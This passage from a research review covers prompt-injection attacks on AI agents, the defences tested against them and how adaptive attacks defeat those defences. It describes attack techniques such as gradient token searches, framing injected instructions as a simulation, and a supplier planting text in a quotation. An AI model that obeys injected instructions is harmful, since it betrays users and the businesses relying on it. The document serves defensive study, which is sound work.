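When a chatbot repeats a claim and links to one of the network's articles, it probably found the claim through web search. When it gives no link, the claim may have come from its training data. Researchers can check by asking again with web search switched off. If the claim disappears, it came from web search, and removing the network's sites from the search results should fix the problem. If it remains, the model probably learned it in training, though perhaps from another website that made the same claim.

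### Confirmed harm

Twitter users' corruption of the chatbot Tay in 2016 is easy to confirm because both the planted messages and the results were public. Most of the attacks in this section would leave much less visible evidence. EchoLeak's victim would have noticed a broken image at most, and a biased recommendation looks like any other. If one victim in five noticed something wrong, one in four of those traced it to planted text, and one in five of those made it public, only one successful attack in 100 would be on record. The real proportions are unknown, so we can't tell from a short list of confirmed cases whether successful attacks are rare.

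Some large thefts that involve AI also have no known link to prompt injection. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and an AI tool inside the company played a part. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that contained malware. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they invited another engineer to a series of fake job interviews and got him to download a coding test that also contained malware.

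On 20 October the attackers used this second engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script on the service that approves transfers.

Constantin doesn't mention injected text at any step. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they could presumably give the tool orders as that employee, without having to hide instructions in a document. Constantin doesn't explain what they had the tool do, so injection remains possible, but nothing published points to it. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert said that the company's own AI tools became part of the hack, which would be true with or without injected text.

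## Which defences against injected text survive an attacker who adapts?

The two main ways to defend against injected text are to make the model better at resisting it and to limit what a deceived model can do. Papers on the first approach have often reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attack is a harder test, because the attacker revises it after seeing how the defence responds. This test is closer to what the supermarket chain would face, since the packaging supplier can rewrite its quotation as often as it likes.

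### Marking, ranking and detecting

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin clearer to the model, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case the model is no longer following it.

Developers can also train the model to treat text differently depending on where it came from. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes three such methods. One, Instruction Hierarchy, fine-tunes a model to give the system prompt priority over lower-ranking text, and OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini. Another, StruQ, puts instructions and data in separate fields and fine-tunes the model to follow instructions only from the instruction field. Reserved tokens mark the fields,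 and the software deletes those tokens from incoming data so that an outsider can't forge them.

SecAlign trains on pairs of responses to the same contaminated input $x$. One response, $y_u$, does what the user asked, and the other, $y_a$, obeys the injection. The training method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_u\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_a\mid x)}\right)$$

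where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour $y_u$ over $y_a$ more strongly than it did originally. It only measures this on the injections in the training set, however, so an attacker can look for wordings that the set doesn't cover.

Detectors leave the main model unchanged and use a second model to look for injections. Most are classifiers trained on examples of clean and malicious text. MELON instead runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with one to summarise the retrieved text. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats the text as the cause.

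### How the near-zero results fell apart

The developers of StruQ and SecAlign had tested them mainly against a single injected instruction to print a fixed word. Jia and colleagues used many different tasks from two benchmarks, and scored attacks from 0 to 1 by how well the model carried out the injected task. A standard handwritten attack still scored fairly low, between 0.03 and 0.14.

They then used a program that searches for strings of tokens that make the attacker's answer more likely. It uses the model's gradients, which show how replacing each token would change the model's output, to choose promising replacements. It tries them, keeps the best one and repeats. This raised the scores to 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ, and to 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign.

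An adaptive version of the attack also imitated the reserved tokens. The software deletes the real ones, so the researchers used the ordinary tokens with the most similar embeddings. This version scored 1.00 on both benchmarks against StruQ, and 0.46 and 0.88 against SecAlign. The tests used only 50 and 25 cases and required access to the model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. But even the handwritten attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 against GPT-4o mini, despite its instruction hierarchy.

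StruQ and SecAlign also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. On one benchmark, its score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. The original papers did not show this because they compared the model's answers with those of a much older model, which even a damaged model could beat.

The detector PromptGuard caught every handwritten attack but also flagged 84% to 89% of clean texts. Another detector, Attention Tracker, had a perfect AUC, a measure of how reliably a detector gives malicious texts higher scores than clean ones. It still missed 69% of attacks on one benchmark because the score above which it flagged a text was set too high.

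False alarms matter even at much lower rates. The search of Common Crawl described earlier found injections on about eight web pages in a million. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every eight pages with real injections.

A few months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). For each defence, they chose a method they thought likely to work. One method was a genetic search, in which a language model rewrites the most successful attacks and a program tests the new versions. Another was to train an attacking model by reinforcement learning. They also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants.

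| Defence against injection | Type | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Detector | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

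Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt defences and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. The successful attacks often didn't need strange strings of tokens. One got past prompt sandwiching by describing the attacker's action as a required step in the user's task, so repeating the task didn't help. Attackers who knew about MELON added a condition telling the model to ignore the injected instructions if it was only summarising, so the second run showed no sign of the attack.

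People did better than the programs. The genetic search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and the search against detectors had access to the detector's confidence score. The results therefore show that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but not how much that would cost a packaging supplier. The researchers also tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which is what most injections found on the web appear to be.

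### Training against an attacker that also learns

Earlier research on image classifiers ran into the same problem. Nasr and colleagues point out that training against a fixed set of attacks failed there, and only training that generated new attacks along the way produced meaningful robustness. Several groups applied this idea to prompt injection in 2026, including OpenAI, which used an automated attacker that learned on a large scale by playing against defending models. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company used this attacker to make GPT-5.6 highly robust to injection, though the attacker has had less training on attacks that take several turns or use images.

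Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained an attacker and a defender that both started from the open model Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker writes text into the results of the defender's tool calls. It can see what the defender does next, though not its private reasoning, and can try again later in the same task. The defender's reward is

$$R_D=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the attack fails and the user's task succeeds}\\-0.2 & \text{if both fail}\\-1 & \text{if the attack succeeds}\end{cases}$$

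so the defender can't do well by refusing everything. Each model also plays against older versions of its opponent, which helps the defender stay resistant to earlier attacks.

This contest reduced the attack success rate from 41.3% for the untrained model to only 25.8%. The researchers then ran the stored attackers against two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and fine-tuned the defender on 5,760 transcripts in which those models had finished the task safely. After this step, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time. The defender completed the user's task without being compromised in 76% of attacked cases, up from 40%.

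The researchers ran these attacks themselves, with an attacker built on the same base model as the defender. They also tried several harder tests:

- When four stored attackers had two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded in 4.97% of cases.
- When they trained an attacker further against the finished defender, its success rate peaked at 0.59%.
- On a separate benchmark, AgentLAB, where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, the success rate was 14.1%, down from 37.4% for the untrained model.

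The AgentLAB result is probably the best guide to how the defence would do against an unfamiliar attacker, because both the attacker and the tasks were new. Another reason to doubt that 0.2% would hold up is that only 0.84% of the main attacks worked on GPT-5.4, which hadn't been through this training. The attacker may simply have been poor at attacking models other than its own base model.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RETA, which trains an agent to check, before each tool call, that the call follows from the user's request. The request is a more stable reference than the style of the retrieved text, because an attacker can keep rewording an injection but can't change the request. The training attacks come from a model that earns extra reward for new strategies, because without that reward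 attacker models tend to find one trick that works and keep rephrasing it.

The researchers tested RETA against six adaptive attack methods, using 40 cases for each of two small models. The attacks' average success rate fell from 32.1% to 2.92% (7 of 240 runs) on Qwen3-4B and from 14.2% to 3.75% (9 of 240) on Llama-3.1-8B. The most successful attack, a genetic search, worked in three of the 40 cases (7.5%) on Qwen3-4B and two (5%) on Llama-3.1-8B. In some of the failures, the model wrote that the injected request was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. In others, it refused to use data that the user's task required.

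Here too the defence's developers ran the tests, although they used attack methods that other researchers had published. Several teams attacked Meta-SecAlign, so their success rates against it give a rough idea of how strong those attacks were. Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time, the six methods in the RETA tests averaged 12.5% on Qwen3-4B, and CoER's attacker succeeded 9.7% of the time. The models, tasks and number of attempts differed, but a gap this large suggests that the 2026 defences have not yet faced attackers as strong as those the 2025 defences faced.

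Changing how an attack is delivered can make it succeed much more often. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, rewrote 48 standard attacks by hand, keeping the attacker's goal but making the harmful action look like part of a normal workflow and happen several steps after the agent read the text. The success rate rose from 6% to 21% against Meta-SecAlign and from 8% to 54% against TSGuard, a detector. Their own defence, trained against an evolving attacker, reduced attack success from 36.4% to 4.2% in their own tests.

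Gray Swan's attacks on Anthropic's models, described earlier, are closer to an outside test. In coding tasks, the strongest of these attacks often succeeded when the models ran without extra detectors. Training has clearly made some current models much harder to steer, but the published evidence doesn't show that a new attacker's success rate would be no higher than 0.2% or 3%.

### Nine configurations and one filter

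Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested how long defences last under sustained attack. They put three secrets, including a login token, in a system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them by direct prompt injection, using ordinary chat messages. Both the attacker and the defended assistant used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the best five and rewrote them for the next round.

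Each response received a leak score of up to 1. An exact copy of a secret earned 0.30, the assistant's name 0.10, and each run of at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt 0.05. The researchers counted a defence as broken at 0.9, the score for all three secrets. They tested most defences until the defence broke or had lasted 500 rounds.

| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| No defence | Revealed the whole system prompt within 25 rounds |
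| Input filter, using fixed patterns and a language model | Broke in round 39 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing secrets | Broke in round 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | Broke in round 84 |
| Priority levels stated in the prompt | Broke in round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | Broke in round 277 |
| Output filter | No leaks in three runs of 500 rounds |
| All defences together | No leaks in three runs of 500 rounds |
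| All defences except the output filter | 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks |

The output filter is a few lines of ordinary code that block any response containing text from the system prompt. An attacker can persuade the model to reveal a secret, but the code will block that string however the attacker words the request. The other defences often looked safe at first. When security rules were placed before and after the user's text, the attacker eventually obtained all three secrets, even though the leak rate was only 0.4% over 25 rounds.

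The 15,000 attacks without a recorded leak show that the filter removes exact copies of strings from the prompt, but they can't show that no information got out. The filter and the researchers' scoring program both search for exact strings, so a response that spelled out the token letter by letter or encoded it would have passed the filter and been counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss paraphrased and encoded leaks.

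The last row of the table complicates the claim that only output filtering held. Without the filter, the worst leak scored 0.10, while leaking a single secret exactly would have scored 0.30. So the other defences, each of which failed on its own, together prevented any exact copy of a secret from leaking in 5,000 attacks. The "priority levels" were only a statement in the prompt, not the trained instruction hierarchy. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

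An output filter suits the problem of leaked passwords because the defender knows in advance which strings must never appear. It doesn't help against the packaging supplier, whose name at the top of a ranking looks the same whether it won fairly or through an injection, and blocking the name would make the assistant useless. A developer can prevent password leaks more simply by keeping passwords out of the prompt and letting ordinary software log in when the model calls a tool.

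### Designing for a model that will be deceived

A known password is unusually easy to protect, but ordinary code can also enforce limits on what an agent does. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a general rule: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

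| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Very little through retrieved text |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the content passed to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
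| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing untrusted text, and another reads it without having tools | Falsify what the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the step that used the message |

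The first design gives the strongest protection but is of little use to the purchasing clerk, whose assistant has to read quotations to compare them. The other designs let the assistant read more, which also gives an attacker more opportunities to manipulate it.

Narrow permissions help with any of these designs. A purchasing assistant needs to read quotations and draft orders, but it has no reason to change a supplier's bank details or email the whole company. Progent, a system that checks tool calls against written rules, can stop an agent from listing private software projects, for example. In tests of false data that imitates trusted records, Choi and colleagues found that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 22.2%. It blocked an attack when a rule covered the value the attacker had changed, but writing rules for every such value in advance is hard.

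### CaMeL on one email task

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers present in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They built it to close a gap they had found in the dual-LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the system.

In Willison's example, a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which looks roughly like this:

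```
message = read_latest_email()
bob = ask_reader("Which address here belongs to Bob?", message)
send_email(to=bob, text="Reminder: we are meeting tomorrow")
```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. Suppose an attacker wrote the latest email and hid instructions in it to forward the user's whole inbox and to give the attacker's address as Bob's.

The first line fetches the email and labels it as untrusted. The planning model never reads it. In the second line, the reading model receives the email and must return something in the form of an email address. It has no tools, so it can't forward the inbox even if it follows an injected instruction to do so, and no line of the program forwards it either. However, the reading model can still return the attacker's address.

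In the plain dual-LLM design, the reminder would now go to the attacker. A reminder may be harmless, but the same trick would work if the user had asked the assistant to send Bob a confidential document. CaMeL stops this by tracking where each value came from. If the program computes $z$ from the values $x_1,\ldots,x_n$, then

$$\mathrm{sources}(z)=\mathrm{sources}(x_1)\cup\cdots\cup\mathrm{sources}(x_n)$$

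The address therefore inherits the email's untrusted label. Before the third line runs, the software checks whether the user trusts the recipient. The attacker's address isn't on the list of trusted recipients, so the software blocks the message or asks the user to approve it.

This design gives two separate protections. One is what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity. If $f_u$ is the program written for the user's request $u$, and $v_1,\ldots,v_{t-1}$ are the values obtained so far, the next tool call is

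$$c_t=f_u(v_1,\ldots,v_{t-1})$$

The attacker can influence the values but can't rewrite $f_u$. Rules about which values may go where provide the other protection. The guarantee covers a single agent and can fail when one agent passes text to another.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in its original evaluation, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, while the agent performed about as well as it did without CaMeL. Later tests by other groups confirm the security but not the performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own competing system completed 59, with a low attack success rate. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's software for the comparison,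 which may have caused some of its failures on ordinary tasks.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also presents a competing system, tested CaMeL with and without its rules. Without them, 138 of 141 injections in one group of tests succeeded when the agent used the model MiMo-v2.5. With them, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Much of the security therefore depends on rules that someone has to write and maintain, because separating the planner from the reader isn't enough.

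The same tests revealed a failure of the separation itself. When a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, the planning model wrote a program that could call any tool named in the file. The attacker could then control the agent without changing the program. CaMeL's developers had excluded a similar case, in which the agent pays whatever a document specifies, from the attacks they aimed to stop. It is unclear what a defence should do here, since the user did ask the agent to obey the file.

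The software also has to be correct. Choi and colleagues found that attacks using false data still succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL's normal version, because values lost their untrusted label when the reading model extracted them. A stricter version, described earlier, fixed this but completed far fewer tasks.

When Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to groups of agents, the loss of performance was modest for the strongest of five models and tended to shrink as models improved. But better planning can't supply information that isn't available until the agent starts work.

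### When the plan has to change

A program written in advance can fail for harmless reasons, such as a missing file or a tool that has changed. To fix such problems, an agent has to read the error message, which an attacker may have written, and revise its plan. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that general-purpose agents can't avoid revising their plans this way. They note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or its rules, so the benchmark overstates how practical fixed plans are. Its attacks are also fixed, so it can overstate how safe a defence is.

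One proposal is to let a model judge suggested changes, but only from a short structured description, such as the old step and the new one. The judge would never see the web page or error message, which would leave an attacker much less room to influence it. An attacker could still try to produce a harmful change that looks reasonable in the description.

Some decisions would remain ambiguous even for a perfect model. For example, a coding agent might read that it must install a certain package to fix a problem. The advice could be genuine, or the package could contain malware, and people regularly follow such advice without checking. Xiang and colleagues think a person or a company policy has to settle these cases.

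Human approval can fail too, because people who receive too many requests start agreeing to everything. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. CaMeL can at least give users more information than the commercial agents described earlier, which sometimes requested approval to click an unnamed button. It tracks which email the address came from and could show the user both. Approval works best if the rules handle routine cases automatically and leave only a few for the user.

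### False content inside a correct plan

An attacker can corrupt the result even if the agent follows its plan exactly. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of dual-LLM agents, states that an injection can't add a tool call but can corrupt an answer that the plan then uses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager. Text planted in a calendar entry can change anything in the message, though not who receives it.

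An attacker can also extract information through a plan's choices. Suppose the program sends an outsider one of two standard replies, depending on the reading model's answer. An injection could make that answer depend on a confidential note, so the outsider learns something about the note from which reply arrives, although neither quotes it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels on data miss this leak unless they also track the program's choices. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the time an agent takes can reveal information too.

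Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's separation to them and finds that small changes to a web page's pixels can still mislead the model that reads the screen. The attack worked even when the system checked the screenshot against the page's code, at a setting sensitive enough to raise many false alarms. An advertiser could use this attack to steer agents to its own products.

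The packaging supplier wants something very similar. If the clerk asks for a ranking, CaMeL's program would fetch the quotations, have the reading model rank them and show the result. An instruction hidden in one quotation could still make the reading model put that supplier first. Every step would follow the plan, and no rule would block the result, because the clerk is supposed to see an answer based on the suppliers' documents.

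The map-reduce design would protect the chain better here. A separate model call would read each quotation and return only a few numbers, such as the price and the delivery time, and ordinary code would calculate the ranking. An injected command could change the supplier's own numbers but not a competitor's. The chain could take delivery records from its own log and check the price again before signing the order. It would still depend on what suppliers and reviewers have written about qualities it has no record of, such as how well a new type of compostable tray holds up.

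## Do different models fall to the same attacks?

A supermarket chain that worries about planted text could use three models from different companies instead of one. Whether that helps depends on transfer, the success of an attack made for one model against another. The chance that one text steers both model $A$ and model $B$ is

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)$$

Suppose the packaging supplier's quotation steers each of three models 30% of the time. If the models fail independently, the chance that it steers one model given that it steers another, $P(B\mid A)$, is also 30%, and it steers all three only 2.7% of the time. If any text that steers one model steers them all, the quotation steers all three 30% of the time, and the two extra models add no protection. Similarly, an attacker who targets many chains with different assistants needs a new text for each assistant if attacks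 don't transfer between them.

### Rerunning the Arena's attacks

Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer with attacks from the Arena, their public competition. They took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, then ran each attack once against all 13 competition models and two others. Models that can't read images got a slightly smaller set. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked against.

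| Attacks that had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke the most resistant model usually worked on weaker ones too, but they rarely transferred in the other direction. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a weakness common to most models to get past strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough for weaker models. If so, the packaging supplier should practise on the most resistant model it can buy access to, even if it doesn't know which model the chain uses.

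The high transfer from Opus has other possible explanations. Participants succeeded against Opus in only about a third of the scenarios, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on any model. Participants could also adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on the next, so some attacks had in effect already been developed against several models. The sample is also small, at 44 attacks, so the lowest rate in that row, 44%, has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

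Gemini 3 Pro is a cleaner test of whether attacks transfer, because it wasn't in the competition, so participants weren't tailoring attacks to it. About 16% of the 2,679 attacks still worked on it, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers also looked for attacks that worked in many scenarios with only small changes. They turned the successful attacks into vectors and grouped those that were nearly identical. The largest group had 63 attacks, all written by one participant using one template. The template told the model that it was inside a simulation and presented the attacker's instructions as the simulation's controls. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The next most widely effective template worked in eight scenarios and on five models.

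Text imitating a model's own reasoning was among the most successful strategies against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open models. This fits the earlier finding that a passage's style can influence a model more than the label showing where the passage came from.

### Token strings and trained attackers

Attacks that rely on meaningless strings of tokens transfer much less. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used a gradient-based search, like the one that beat StruQ, to find strings that made the small open model Qwen3-4B obey injected instructions. They then tried successful strings on seven other models. The attacks succeeded in 22% to 36% of runs on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

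Hofer and colleagues saw a similar difference with attacks in plain language. Text that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B on the first try but mostly failed on GPT-5. The attacks that did work on GPT-5 used the task the user had already set.

An attacker's skill can also transfer to new targets. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model whose final target was GPT-5.6-Terra. They then had it attack six models it had not attacked in training, with ten attempts at each of 560 test cases.

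| Target | Single attempts that succeeded | Cases with a success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (final training target) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Before training, the attacker succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases on any of the six models. In most cases, it got past SecOPD, a defence designed to resist adaptive attacks, even though it had not been trained against that defence. None of the six was an Anthropic model.

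Updating a model may not help much either. Yin and colleagues trained the attacker further against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, raising the attacker's success rate within ten attempts to 82.3%. It then succeeded in 73.9% of cases against version 1.3, which Meta had reported was more resistant to injection.

The attacker wrote new text for each case, so these results don't show that one text would work on all six models. The packaging supplier can write a separate quotation for each of three chains that use three different models. But if one chain gives the same quotation to three models, that quotation has to work on all of them.

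### How many attacks does it take to break a pool?

Transfer rates compare models two at a time, but an attacker facing a whole pool of models wants to know how many different attacks it will need. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, turned this into a measure. Systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool, divided by the number of models in the pool. If $C(x)$ is the set of models that attack $x$ breaks, $M$ is the number of models and $s$ is the chosen share, then

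$$\mathrm{SAR}_s=\frac{1}{M}\,\min\Big\{|V| : \Big|\bigcup_{x\in V}C(x)\Big|\ge sM\Big\}$$

where $V$ is a set of attacks.

In a hypothetical pool of three models, A, B and C, one attack breaks A and B, another breaks only B, and a third breaks only C. An attacker needs two attacks to break all three models, one for A and B and one for C, so the value is 2/3. Breaking two of the three takes only one attack, so the value is 1/3. The value for breaking all three would also be 1/3 if a single attack broke the whole pool, and it would be 1 if every model needed its own attack. Every model can be broken in each of these cases, so testing the models separately would not reveal the difference.

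A low value therefore means the models share weaknesses. A high value is harder to interpret because the researchers also assign 1 to a pool that no set of attacks can break.

Finding the exact minimum number of attacks is impractical for large models. The researchers instead used a program that searches for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside and repeats the search on the rest. This method may use more attacks than necessary, so it can overestimate robustness.

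They used the measure to study distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They trained every model in a pool on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the mean number of attacks needed to break every model, across 100 harmful requests.

| Pool | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After Claude's outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
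| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

In another pool, of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced systemic robustness (measured by the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the pool) by 15.0%. It reduced the models' average individual robustness by only 5.3%.

These attacks were jailbreaks of open models, not prompt injections. Each added a string of tokens to a harmful request, and the researchers had full access to the models while searching for the strings. Such strings transfer poorly between model families, so the number of attacks needed could be quite different for injections in plain language.

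The means also include requests for which the program never broke the whole pool. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues gave these the maximum score, so some of the decline may come from models becoming breakable rather than from models coming to share weaknesses. The before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of a common teacher from the effect of extra training in general. Separating them would require a second pool in which each model learned from a different teacher.

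### Shared mistakes without an attacker

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes on ordinary questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

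When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across different companies and designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

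The random baseline probably makes the similarity look greater than it is. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as making the same error.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate CVs against job descriptions, then simulated firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only about 0.3% ($0.75^{20}$) would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, but applying to more firms still helped applicants much less than it might seem.

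*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports even stronger correlations in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because of how he defined an error. It was the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so both models' errors subtract the same number. Suppose two programs picked their probabilities at random between 0 and 1, and half of the events happened. Their errors would have a correlation of

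$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(o)}{\mathrm{Var}(o)+\mathrm{Var}(p)}=\frac{1/4}{1/4+1/12}=0.75$$

where $o$ is the outcome and $p$ is a forecast. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often the events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests that overlapping web text in their training data may be one cause, along with similar post-training and similar designs.

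### How many independent models is a group worth?

If $N$ models' errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With independent errors, it would be $\sigma^2/N$. The group is therefore worth

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied this formula to agents that had to choose between a true and a false answer. Copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, so ten of them count as $10/(1+9\times0.68)$, or about 1.4. For agents from different model families the correlation was 0.40, and ten count as about 2.2.

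Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number of independent agents, $N_{\text{eff}}$, can never exceed $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between agents. That limit is about 1.5 for copies of one model and 2.5 for models from different families. In a simulated betting market, groups of 5 to 40 copies of Llama 3.1 8B were right 66% to 70% of the time, while a single copy was right 70% of the time.

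Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation between copies to direct preference optimisation, the training method also used in SecAlign. It raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The comparison between families used only four small models, and the questions were about common misconceptions, which may make models look more alike than they would on other subjects.

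These correlations are a poor measure of how well several models resist attack, because they are averages over ordinary questions, whereas an attacker chooses the input. Two models can disagree on most hard questions and still share one rare weakness, which is enough for an attacker. A single value of $\rho$ also can't represent the one-way pattern in the Arena, where attacks on Opus worked on Qwen but attacks on Qwen never worked on Opus. Still, correlated errors weaken a majority vote even when nobody is attacking.

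### The monoculture argument

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without a shock like crop disease.

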